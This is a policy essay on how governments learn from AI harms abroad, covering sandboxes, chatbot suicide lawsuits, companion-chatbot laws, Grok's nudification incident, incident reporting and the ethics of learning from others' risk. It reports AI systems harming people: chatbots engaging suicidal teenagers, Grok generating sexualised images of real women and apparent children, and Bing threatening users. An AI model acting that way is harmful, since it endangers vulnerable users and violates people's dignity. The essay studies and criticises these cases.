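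In *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act*, Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) place sandboxes within a wider map of settings where authorities, companies and affected people could learn from one another. They argue that the Act leaves a lot unsettled, including how national authorities will interpret technical standards and whether people's rights will get the same protection in every country. They propose adapting the EU's existing open-data policies to share lessons quickly between these settings.

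The proposed common formats suit the problem well. If 27 countries each describe incidents in their own terms, someone has to translate and reconcile the reports before anyone can count the incidents, as researchers had to do with American crash reports. But common formats would not help with reports that companies refuse to release. Getting those would require changes to confidentiality rules.

The Commission proposed common principles for sandboxes on 9 September 2026, and the member states reached an agreement in early December. Common principles could make results from one country easier to use in another. They could also let companies take the same lightly supervised trial to the country that scrutinizes it least, unless authorities tell each other about refused trials as well as successful ones.

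### Whether a sandbox is deregulation by another name

Critics say sandboxes let companies escape rules by presenting their work as an experiment. In the United States this dispute has centred on the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, it would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years. The waivers would last two years at a time, and the White House science office could overrule an agency that refused one.

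Public Citizen opposed the bill, arguing that it would turn the public into test subjects. Cruz replied that a sandbox is not a free pass, because companies would have to explain how they would manage the risks and would still be subject to other laws. Supporters also argue that some federal rules predate AI and needlessly block useful products, and that conditional waivers are a better way to identify those rules than repeal.

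That reply is convincing for a short trial designed to answer a question. It is much less convincing for a ten-year waiver, because a company could build a national business around it and a later government would find it hard to withdraw. The power to overrule an agency also matters, because it could let an office whose job includes promoting technology take the decision away from the agency that knows the product.

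Utah's trial looks more like an experiment. It has a time limit and fixed stages, and the office can end it at any time for any reason. However, Public Citizen argues that even a narrow trial can make AI prescribing seem normal before there is enough independent evidence for it. Mello worries about "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted product without the same scrutiny. Both concerns are reasonable. The office's director can amend Doctronic's safety protocol in writing. The signed agreement calls for doctors to review every renewal for 1,000 patients in the next stage, but Fierce Healthcare describes that stage as a review of only 10% of cases.

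If the company does move straight to sampling, the state will lose the most informative part of its trial. The 1,000 patients in that part are the only ones for whom the AI is supposed to act alone while a doctor still checks everything it did.

### Small numbers and selected users

Regulatory sandboxes are the best source of good records. Utah's regulators know how many requests the AI in their sandbox received, which ones it approved and how often a doctor disagreed with it, whereas American regulators still don't know how far most self-driving cars have travelled. Regulators elsewhere can also read the sandbox agreement to see what the company had to do.

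The evidence from Utah's trial is much weaker on exposure, meaning which patients use the system. Doctronic's patients chose to use a chatbot, passed an online identity check and already had a prescription written by a human. People who are confused about their medicines, or who can't photograph a label, may be missing from the data, but a national service would have to serve them. Utah's patients may also be healthier or younger than other people on the same drugs.

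A trial of this size is most useful for learning about frequent problems and design. Utah has learned that nearly a third of the cases its AI escalates to doctors are escalated unnecessarily, and it has reconsidered which drugs belong on the list and whether the AI needs health records. Another state could use these lessons without assuming that its patients resemble Utah's, but the trial is too small to show whether the AI kills one patient in 10,000.

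Larger numbers will come only if the trial reaches its final stage, which has no limit on patients. Doctors will by then check at most one renewal in ten, so most patient use will occur when the trial is recording less. For the most serious harms, the state could cheaply fill this gap by matching renewals against hospital admissions and deaths, and by doing the same for patients whose doctors renewed the same drugs. Products released without a trial reach far more people than Utah's chatbot will, usually with neither doctors' checks nor matched hospital and death records.

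## AI products released without a trial, and the rules their harms prompted

ChatGPT became available in most of the world on the same day in November 2022, and companion chatbots, which companies design to act as friends or partners, spread almost as widely through app stores. A strict government had little chance to watch another country first, because its own residents were already users. Bengio and colleagues report that by early 2026 at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Governments of countries where few people use AI could therefore still learn from countries where many do, even though their own rules had not kept the products out.

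A government can also learn after a product's release, if it reads about harm abroad and changes its rules before the same harm becomes common at home. Fake nude images of real people and deaths linked to chatbots both have a long enough record to test how often this happens.

### What the chatbot lawsuits disclosed

The first widely reported death was in Europe. In March 2023 a Belgian widow told a newspaper that her husband had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the app Chai. The American cases came later but produced much more evidence, because the families sued.

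Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. According to StateScoop, he had used a chatbot on the companion service Character.AI day and night and told it he was considering suicide. His death became widely known only when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued in October 2024. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August (Tech Justice Law Project, 2025).

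The Raines' complaint includes figures from OpenAI's own monitoring. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the boy mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times. The system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence. OpenAI was recording signs of danger while Raine was alive, but outsiders learned of them only through the lawsuit filed after his death.

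OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims in court that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. OpenAI also says that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so a foreign regulator can read the two sides' opposing accounts but not the full transcripts. Regulators will learn little more from Garcia's case, since Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it.

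These cases can't show how many deaths chatbots cause. A 2026 survey cited in the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots. Roughly 1,400 Americans aged 13 to 17 kill themselves each year, so we would expect about 900 of them to be chatbot users even if chatbots had no effect. The same report finds documented harms but little evidence about cause and effect across the population. The transcripts are more informative, because a chatbot that discusses methods of suicide with a child is unsafe whatever the overall death rate.

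### Which later rules cite the deaths

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has the clearest link to a death elsewhere. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025) quotes the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote that a Florida teenager's suicide had made the danger to children "evident". Padilla's office says the teenager's mother, Megan Garcia, testified for the bill at several hearings. The death of the Raines' son in California cannot have prompted the bill, because the state Senate passed it 28 to 5 in June 2025, before the Raines sued. His death may have helped the bill in the Assembly, which passed it 59 to 1 two weeks after they sued.

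The law requires operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content and referring users to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind the user every three hours that it is not human. But the Assembly removed a requirement for outside audits, which would have given other governments more safety evidence.

Californian children were using the same services as children in Florida, so California was not a strict state that had waited while Florida took the risk. New York had passed similar rules before California, earlier in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts three states with such laws in force and nine whose laws start in 2027. Florida is not on the list, although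 its attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026. Florida, where the harm occurred, was slower to change its rules than some other states, as Arizona was after the Uber crash.

Twelve similar laws do not show that twelve governments learned from evidence elsewhere. In Colorado, for example, a 13-year-old girl had died. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reports that technology companies are trying to write state rules that exempt some of their main products, so similar wording may come from the same lobbyists.

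The foreign deaths probably made Australia's codes on companion chatbots easier to justify, but they did not start the process. The country's online safety regulator, eSafety, told the industry to draft codes in July 2024, three months before Garcia sued, and registered those covering companion chatbots in September 2025. eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots that encourage suicide* mentions recent reports of "tragic consequences" without naming a country. The regulator also cites Australian reports of children as young as ten spending up to five hours a day with AI companions.

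In the European Union, most of the evidence that officials cite comes from Europe. Negreiro and Anaç (2026) wrote in May, in *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate*, that the EU had no specific law on companions. In July, Fegert and Melchior (2026), two experts advising the European Commission, published their recommendations in *Child safety online*. They cite a 2023 news story about the Belgian death as evidence of the risk that chatbots incite suicide. They also cite a survey in four European countries in which more than 86% of teenagers used AI tools, and more than half of those users discussed intimate or personal problems with them. The consumer group BEUC helped test three services for *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026).

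The Commission proposed the KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. It would bar designs likely to make children emotionally dependent and require providers to assess risks before release (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The American lawsuits were well known in Europe by then and may have added urgency, but Europe could have learned of the danger from the Belgian case alone.

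American lawsuits can protect children abroad without any foreign law, because companies tend to change a product everywhere at once. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety as OpenAI and Meta Roll Out Controls*, safety pledges such as OpenAI's parental controls came from the lawsuits. It can be hard to tell which country's pressure caused a change. After Australia's eSafety regulator demanded information from Character.AI in October 2025, the company restricted open-ended chat with its companions. eSafety lists this among the changes that followed its notice, but Character.AI was also facing lawsuits and proposed legislation in the United States.

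### Fake nude images

Nudification tools turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. In September 2023, more than 20 girls in Almendralejo, Spain, found that boys they knew had made and shared such images of them. Schools in New Jersey and Texas had similar cases that autumn. The American cases led fairly directly to the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them. The United States is generally more permissive on AI than the EU, but it had a national law aimed at this harm well before the EU banned the tools.

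The largest incident began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X started asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that about three million were sexualised and that some 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate for children rests on roughly a hundred images in the sample, so it could easily be off by a fifth, and by more if the group misclassified images. Estimates outside this incident are less reliable. Bengio and colleagues describe data on how common and severe such harms are as limited.

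Victims lived in many countries, and governments reacted at about the same time. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about two weeks and lifted the blocks a few weeks later, after X promised safeguards. Britain and the EU opened investigations in January. In February the British government announced that it would bring all AI chatbots under its rules on illegal content (UTS, 2026), and the prime minister cited the action taken over Grok.

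The EU's ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. There is good evidence that Grok influenced it. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no such ban, but members of the European Parliament called for one in January, citing Grok as their example, and lawmakers then added it to the amendment. Australia and Britain had already announced plans to ban these tools before the Grok incident, in September and December 2025, so Grok seems to have sped up a ban that Europe might have adopted anyway. It must also have helped that the EU was already amending the Act.

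| Rule | Harm | When it became public | Dates of the rule | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Death in Florida, February 2024 | October 2024 | Signed October 2025, in force January 2026 | Strong; the author cites the death |
| Australia's codes | Unnamed cases, and heavy use by Australian children | By September 2025 | Ordered July 2024, in force March 2026 | Weak for foreign deaths |
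| EU's KIDS Act | Death in Belgium, 2023 | March 2023 | Proposed September 2026 | Moderate; the Commission's advisers cite it |
| EU's nudification ban | Grok images of people in many countries, from December 2025 | Within days | In force July 2026, applied from December 2026 | Strong for the timing, weaker for the idea |

Only the California case clearly involves one jurisdiction acting on harm in another. The EU was responding partly to harm at home, since Europeans were among Grok's victims.

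### Products that reached Europe late

The EU has sometimes received AI products later than the United States. Google released its chatbot Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but not in the EU until July, after the Irish privacy regulator said it had not received enough information. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 and in the EU in March 2025. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU about five months after the American launch.

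These gaps resemble launch lags for drugs, but the companies and regulators were mostly arguing about privacy and competition law, not waiting for news of injuries. In Bard's case, the delay gave the Irish regulator time to get answers and changes from Google, which benefited Europeans. There is little sign that American users' experiences affected the outcome.

A national ban can also serve as a natural experiment. Action by Italy's privacy regulator took ChatGPT offline there from the end of March to 28 April 2023, while it stayed available in the rest of Europe. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while Italians' use of tools for getting around the block rose. In a later version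 with more than 36,000 programmers, they found that less experienced Italians temporarily produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became slower at routine tasks. A team led by Jeremy Bertomeu found that during the ban, Italian companies more exposed to generative AI had stock returns about 9% lower than those of less exposed companies.

The two programming results differ, which is a reason not to rely on either. All three analyses also measure what people lost when the product was unavailable, whereas a strict regulator wants to know what harm the ban prevented. Four weeks is too short to detect an effect on emotional dependence, and a country of 59 million people is too small for a month's ban to show an effect on something as rare as suicide, especially if many users evade it.

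Some American state laws took effect in 2025 or 2026 and others will take effect in 2027, which may allow a better experiment. But if a company gives every American the safeguards that California requires, children in other states will benefit too, and a comparison between states will understate what the law achieved.

### Who reports AI incidents

The AI Incident Database, a volunteer project, collects cases from submissions and press reports. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches news articles. Both depend heavily on journalists and on English-language coverage. When a death linked to a chatbot in the United States leads to a lawsuit, the public complaint can quote the chats, and reporters can cover it the same day. A similar death in a country where families rarely sue may never enter a database. We know about the Belgian case because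 a widow talked to a newspaper.

Laws are starting to require companies to report serious incidents, but with large gaps. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report them within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. However, the EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, and most companion chatbots are unlikely to count as high-risk. Developers of the most capable general models must already report serious incidents to the European Commission. Since January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents", mainly those involving stolen models, loss of control or catastrophic harm. A chatbot's role in one teenager's suicide would not normally meet that definition.

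SB 243 covers such cases more directly. From July 2027, companion chatbot operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data, including how often operators referred users to crisis services. Companies that detect more warning signs will report more referrals, so a high number could reflect either a dangerous product or careful monitoring.

For *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* (2026), Australia's eSafety regulator required four American companion services to answer questions about July to September 2025. Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm worldwide, Chai 28 and Nomi two. Chub AI had no rule against such content, so it had no breaches to count. In eSafety's survey of 1,950 Australian children, 5% had used Character.AI and 1% had used Chai. Character.AI had 23 times as many reports as Chai with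 perhaps five times as many young users. Its higher count may well reflect better recording, since it was the only one of the four services that directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. Chai did not direct users to help even though the Belgian death had been public for more than two years.

eSafety did not have to wait for an Australian death, or for an American court, to get this information. It could demand answers because the services had Australian users and the law threatened fines of up to A$825,000 a day for not replying. Chub AI responded by withdrawing from the country. A smaller market might find that more companies leave, which would protect its children from those services but end its source of information about them.

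Some of the most important records never become reports. According to slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU-backed site, OpenAI staff flagged a user for conversations linked to potential violence, and the company banned the account. That user later carried out the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI, a US company, contacted the Canadian police only after the shooting.

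### Whether to wait for evidence

Governments disagree about how much evidence of harm they need before regulating AI. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accept that evidence is essential but argue that demanding too much of it before regulating makes it harder to obtain.

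Casper and colleagues give several reasons why the existing evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also easier to measure than others, and a system can work well for a long time before it fails badly. Much AI research depends on money from the companies that regulation would affect. Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more proof to the tobacco industry's tactics. The comparison is fair as a warning, but it does not show that any particular call is made in bad faith.

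A company may also prefer not to know about its product's dangers. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers advise firms against writing down dangers, because the documents can be used against the firms in court. In the Raine case, OpenAI's own counts of flagged messages became some of the strongest evidence against it, and the family would have had less to use if the company had monitored nothing.

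Their solution separates rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it, such as duties to register models, document tests and report incidents. They argue that uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone the first kind but is a reason to adopt the second kind soon. They list 15 measures of the second kind and check whether seven jurisdictions had adopted them as of February 2025. Only the EU fully required monitoring reports after release. Only the EU and Brazil met the goal on incident reporting, and Brazil's bill had passed only its Senate. The United States fully met one of the 15, by having an AI safety institute. The country that was the most important source of early experience with AI was therefore among those that required the least record-keeping, although California and New York have since passed reporting laws.

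Critics reply that hasty rules may target the wrong harm. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) argues that many chatbot bills copy measures that did not work for social media, including age checks and blanket bans. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to an earlier version of SB 243 partly because it was unclear whether chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting adults.

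The KIDS Act partly supports this objection. Because children can become more attached to a chatbot that remembers them, the proposal would stop chatbots from reusing earlier conversations by default. But, as Roeingh points out, a chatbot with no record that a child talked about suicide last night may miss the danger today. The proposal makes an exception for safety, though companies would have to decide what it covers. It also exempts micro and small enterprises from monitoring after release. Two of the four services that Australia questioned had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation, so the exemption could easily cover the companies that most need monitoring.

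SB 243 shows that a rule prompted by one death may only partly address the next. It requires referrals to crisis services, but OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Raine more than 100 of them. If that is true, referrals were not enough. The law also requires operators to prevent chatbots from producing suicidal content, and this requirement bears much more directly on what the Raines allege.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Ambrose also supports transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Casper and colleagues make the stronger case on reporting rules, which are easy to correct and make later rules better informed. They probably understate the burden on small companies, as Chub AI's departure from Australia suggests, but it isn't obvious that a country is worse off when a service leaves rather than explain how it protects children.

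### Harm that crosses borders or cannot be undone

Waiting to allow a product protects a country only if the harm stays where the product is already allowed. Refusing a drug spares a country's residents most of its side effects, but banning a nudification tool does not stop someone abroad from using it on photographs of them. X blocked some of Grok's image functions only in places where such images were illegal, which did not protect people there from users elsewhere.

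In the earlier two-country example, this quickly removes the advantage of waiting. At *L* = 90, a launch was worth 8 to the waiting country and 6 to the two together. If a harmful product also causes a fraction *c* of that harm in the waiting country, that country's expected gain falls to 8 − 18*c*. The launch makes the two countries worse off in total once *c* exceeds one third, and the waiting country itself worse off once *c* exceeds 44%.

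The example also assumes that the launching country can withdraw a harmful product after one period. Grünenthal could stop selling thalidomide, and the number of new cases then fell. A developer that has released a model's weights, the files needed to run it, cannot recall the copies. If the harm continues through the second period, the waiting country's threshold falls from 44% to 22%. That country may learn what is wrong with the product and still be unable to stop the damage. Intimate images pose a similar problem on a smaller scale, because removing a picture from a platform does not delete the copies people have saved.

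For the worst harms, there may be no useful accident to learn from. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If someone used a model to start an epidemic in a permissive country, a strict one would have perhaps a few weeks' warning. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench ineffective rules and waiting can leave people exposed. Waiting would do far more harm in an epidemic, so governments would have to rely on test results and near misses.

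Governments could agree on common rules to limit such harm, but they also compete for AI companies. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects them to face a choice between letting companies exploit the loosest rules and splitting the world into incompatible regimes. He thinks countries with similar interests may form clubs with shared rules, although rivalry will make this harder. Members could share incident reports and test results, but they would still be exposed to whatever countries outside the club allowed.

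## Is it fair to learn from other people's risk?

When governments share incident reports, other countries can learn from injuries that their own people did not suffer. Reading a foreign report adds no harm, because the accident has already happened. Anyone who thinks a strict government acts unfairly by learning this way must object to something else, such as its failure to share the burden, or the poverty or lack of consent of the people exposed.

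### What a watching government owes

The argument that a strict country owes something starts from the principle of fair play. Klosko (1987) recounts in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation* that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated this principle in 1955, holding that when people run a joint enterprise by rules that limit their freedom, those who benefit owe them similar restraint. The political philosopher John Rawls later wrote that we should not gain from other people's cooperation "without doing our fair share". Applied to countries, the argument is that people in a permissive country suffer injuries that produce knowledge, and a strict country that benefits from that knowledge owes a share of the burden.

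The fair-play argument is weakest in assuming a joint enterprise. Rawls's definition, which Simmons quotes in *The Principle of Fair Play*, requires a just and mutually beneficial scheme that works only if nearly everyone cooperates and that asks some sacrifice of each person. Arizona and California were not running such a scheme when they set different rules for self-driving cars. Countries can also learn about a new drug before nearly all of them have launched it. Since it is sometimes efficient for one country to wait, a strict country can't owe its neighbour an equal share of the danger. It could at most owe money, staff or data.

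Robert Nozick rejected the principle of fairness even for real cooperative schemes. He imagined 364 neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns to run it for a day, playing records and telling stories. You have sometimes enjoyed listening, and now it is your turn. Nozick thought you owe nothing, because you might rather have neither the entertainment nor the work, and nobody can hand out benefits and then demand something in return. A strict government could reply that it never asked other jurisdictions to take the risk.

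Simmons answers that accepting a benefit is different from just receiving it. In his example, Jones votes against digging a neighbourhood well and refuses to pay for it, then takes water from it every night. Jones never consented to the scheme, but he went out of his way to use it, so he owes his share. People who can't easily avoid a benefit, such as police patrols, accept it only if they take it willingly, think it worth the price and know whose efforts provide it.

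Governments both receive and accept benefits from other countries' risk. A country whose teenagers get a safer chatbot because American families sued its maker has merely received a benefit. Britain's drug regulator, the MHRA, clearly accepts one, because it has made other regulators' work part of its own procedure. It asks applicants for every available version of a foreign assessment and a summary of the product's worldwide history. A government that postpones a decision to read foreign injury reports is in much the same position as Jones.

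However, Jones's neighbours dug the well to get water, whereas a permissive country usually allows a product for the sake of its own patients, drivers or companies, and many of them gain from it. Keeping good records is the extra work that mostly helps foreigners. The easiest claim to defend is therefore that a watching government owes a share of the cost of following up patients, running databases and checking reports.

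Klosko thinks that people can owe a contribution towards benefits they never accepted. He argues that Nozick's examples, such as the public address system, seem convincing because they involve luxuries. If a small territory faces massacre by its neighbours and its residents organise a defence, a resident who refuses to help is free riding, even if he never chose to join the scheme. Klosko sets three conditions for such an obligation: the benefit must be worth the burden of providing it, everyone in the community must need it for an acceptable life, and the scheme must share burdens and benefits fairly.

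Knowing that a sedative causes birth defects plausibly meets the second condition, but knowing that a driver-assistance system misreads speed limits probably doesn't. Klosko also limits his argument to the community that a scheme directly benefits, setting aside spillovers such as the advantage a country gets when its neighbour keeps order. Knowledge from foreign accidents is a spillover of this kind, so his argument applies between countries only once they have set up a common scheme, as the American and European drug agencies have begun to do by exchanging warnings. Klosko argues too that people who already owe support to a scheme for its essential benefits can owe support for its optional ones, if the whole package remains fair and worthwhile. A network that exists to detect the next thalidomide could then ask its members to help pay for monitoring lesser harms.

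A strict country might object that the permissive country acted recklessly and deserves nothing. Rawls limited the principle of fair play to just schemes, but Simmons argues that people who accept the benefits of an unjust scheme still owe something in proportion to what they take, although they also have good reason to oppose the injustice. This seems right for accident evidence, provided the money goes to the right people. Arizona has no claim to payment for its lax oversight of Uber, but the people it exposed to risk might.

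### Who agreed to be exposed

Another complaint is that people often haven't consented. Researchers need people's informed consent to experiment on them, and releasing a poorly understood product early is effectively an experiment, so it seems to require consent too.

Patients who take a new drug come closest to consenting. They choose it with a doctor's advice and hope to get better. But they are agreeing to treatment, and nobody can warn them of a harm the trials were too small to reveal. The children thalidomide injured before birth had no choice.

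Drivers who buy a driver-assistance feature get a convenience they wanted and can switch it off. Their consent means less if a name such as "Full Self-Driving" leads them to expect too much. They also cannot consent for everyone else on the road. Elaine Herzberg, the pedestrian whom Uber's test car killed, had not agreed to the test and stood to gain almost nothing from it. The same is true of women whose photographs strangers altered with Grok.

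van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, accepts that releasing a technology is a social experiment when people have too little experience of its use to judge its risks. But he rejects individual consent as the test. It is often impossible to identify everyone a technology might affect, and asking them all would give each person a veto, however large the benefits to others. The information they would need may not exist either. Two earlier writers on engineering ethics, Martin and Schinzinger, suggested that a group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests. Van de Poel replies that a unanimous group would be too strict a requirement and that a majority vote may not be consent at all.

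He started instead from four principles of medical ethics. He matched them to the articles of three codes on human research (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American federal rules) and rewrote the results for technology. This produced 16 conditions, which the table compares with two earlier cases.

| Principle | Van de Poel's conditions | Uber's tests in Arizona | Doctronic's trial in Utah |
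|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | No other reasonable way to learn; monitoring that protects privacy; readiness to adapt or stop; contained risks; gradual growth; flexibility; no damage to society's resilience | No required reports; the state stopped the tests after a death | Monthly reports and fixed stages; the state can stop at any time |
| Do good | Reasonable hope of social benefit; clear responsibilities | Possible future benefit; little state oversight | Possible benefit where doctors are scarce; written duties, but unclear liability |
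| Respect autonomy | People know about the experiment, can influence it and can leave; democratically legitimate bodies approve it | An elected governor approved; pedestrians had no practical way to leave | The legislature created the scheme; patients choose the AI and can ask for a doctor |
| Be just | Extra protection or benefit for vulnerable people, or their exclusion; fair shares of risk and benefit; reversible harm or compensation | Other road users bore risk for little in return | Patients who bear the risk get the service and keep the right to sue |

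Utah does better, partly because a prescription service can limit its trial to people who sign up, which is impossible when testing cars on public roads. Van de Poel relies on democratic approval when people can't choose whether to take part, and he recognises that a majority might sacrifice a few people for its own benefit. His remaining conditions on autonomy and justice are meant to prevent this. Since pedestrians can't realistically withdraw from traffic, they depend much more on limits to the risk and on compensation.

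The Declaration of Helsinki calls on researchers to register studies in a public database and publish the results, but none of the 16 conditions in his framework requires either step. A technology could meet all of them without foreign regulators learning what happened.

If people did not consent to a product's risks, the blame falls mainly on the company and the government that allowed the product, since a country that only observes the results has not exposed anyone. A country shares the blame if it helps arrange the exposure, for instance by encouraging its companies to test abroad. A strict regulator that discovers a specific danger should also warn countries where people are still using the product, even if further injuries would give it better evidence.

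A watching country also can't excuse such behaviour by the value of the knowledge it gains. Klosko considers experiments on unwilling people that would bring everyone enormous benefits, and doubts that the benefits would justify them. He thinks such experiments might be acceptable if they could probably avert a plague that threatened to kill much of the population. Few decisions about drugs or cars have stakes that high.

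### Rich places that choose and poor places that can't

A country can consent to an arrangement and still get an unfair deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, and uses the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's point that both sides may gain from an exploitative deal. Suppose a trader meets a hiker who is dying of thirst and demands $1,000 for some water. The hiker is better off buying the water than going without it, but worse off than if the price were fair.

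Contrary to one objection, a deal can be wrong even if it leaves both sides better off and the seller was free to refuse to deal at all. An employer has no duty to create a job, but if it creates one, it may not pay women half what it pays men.

One country exploits another only if the other is vulnerable and the first takes an unfair share of the gains. This rarely describes rich permissive places. Arizona invited Uber, the United States deliberately sped up its drug reviews, and the Netherlands volunteered to approve Tesla's system before its neighbours. Each could have refused, and its residents got the product early. Some people in these places may still have had a bad deal, but their own governments are responsible for that.

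Patients in poorer countries may have much less choice. If they can't afford the established treatment, an unproven one may be the best on offer. This led to a fierce argument over trials of HIV treatment in the 1990s. By 1994, research had shown that intensive treatment with zidovudine sharply reduced the transmission of HIV from mothers to their babies. Rich countries soon adopted it, but many others couldn't afford it, so researchers looked for a shorter and cheaper course. Public Citizen's *Press Release on Editorial in NEJM on U.S. Double Standard* (1997) describes 15 studies in countries including Thailand, Uganda and the Dominican Republic. The American government funded at least nine of them.

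Many of the trials gave some of the women a placebo. In September 1997, two Public Citizen doctors condemned the trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An editorial in the same issue, Angell (1997), likened the trials to the Tuskegee study, in which the American government followed poor Black men with syphilis without treating them, long after penicillin became widely available. Two members of the journal's editorial board resigned over the comparison.

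Studdert and Brennan (1998) set out both sides in *Clinical trials in developing countries*. Critics objected that researchers were withholding a treatment known to work, while two similar studies in the United States gave every participant antiretroviral drugs. Defenders replied that acceptable risk depends on a country's wealth and diseases, that host governments and ethics committees had approved, and that the women had agreed to take part. They also argued that a placebo trial needs fewer people, gives a faster answer, and shows whether the cheap course of drugs works better than no treatment, which was the choice many countries faced.

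In February 1998 the Thai trial found that the short course cut transmission by 51%, and its sponsors stopped using placebos there and in a second trial in Côte d'Ivoire. Both sides said the result proved them right. The result gave poorer countries a treatment they were more likely to afford, but it also showed that mothers in the placebo group had gone without something that worked.

Wertheimer's distinction explains much of the disagreement. If the women would otherwise have received nothing, the placebo group was no worse off than without a trial. But it was worse off than it would have been in a trial that gave everyone an effective drug, which rich sponsors could presumably have paid for. It therefore matters whether such a trial could have answered the same question. Studdert and Brennan describe a Harvard ethics committee that considered a placebo group for another Thai study and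 rejected it, because comparing three short drug courses with a long one would be enough.

The critics are convincing wherever such a design is possible. But Studdert and Brennan warn that demanding the same standard of care everywhere would rule out many, perhaps all, placebo trials in poorer countries. Those countries might wait longer for treatments they can afford. The zidovudine trials were at least meant to help people like the participants. They would be much harder to defend if their results had mainly served patients in the sponsors' own countries.

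### Ethics dumping and AI in poorer countries

The European Commission calls the export of unethical research practices to poorer countries "ethics dumping". Some researchers do it deliberately. The Biologist's *What is ethics dumping?* gives the example of a European researcher who experimented on wild-caught monkeys in Kenya, which the law at home would not have allowed. Others do it because they don't know better or wrongly believe that poverty justifies a lower standard.

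A code of conduct now forbids such double standards. According to the University of Lancashire's *Preventing Ethics Dumping with a Global Code of Conduct for Research*, the European Commission adopted it in 2018 and applies it to research that the EU funds. Publishers, universities and research networks have since backed the code, now called the TRUST Code. However, it covers research, and an ordinary product launch is not formally research. A company that sells an unproven product where the rules are loose may therefore expose many more people than a trial would, without coming under the code.

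The best evidence suggests that few independent audits have been published of AI systems used in poorer regions. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, counted fewer than 20 published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia in the past decade. Other researchers had documented 234 algorithms in the public sector of Latin America alone. This is a different problem from the one critics sometimes raise, that AI companies learn from other people's risk by testing their systems on poorer populations.

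The few audits found serious faults. One covered a system that used 280 pieces of information to score 3.9 million Latin American children for their risk of harm. In practice the system detected poverty, and it often scored children unlike any in its training data. The auditors finished their report in 2020, but it has never been published. In Buenos Aires, a court-ordered examination found that a facial recognition system, which the law restricted to a list of fugitives, had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the list.

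If companies were using these populations as a test, someone should be collecting the results. Companies may be learning privately, but regulators and the people exposed are learning almost nothing. Many of the systems also belong to national governments, not foreign companies. Academic audits in India found that commercial face and speech recognition worked much worse on Indian users than on Western benchmarks, which suggests that the makers had tested too little on Indians before selling to them.

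Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for Eticas, which carries out audits, so they have an interest in showing that more are needed. They could also have missed some local work. Still, they find no published audit that meets their strict definition in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean, and a few missed cases would not change the result much. People in those regions bear the risks of early use without producing the evidence that might protect them or anyone else.

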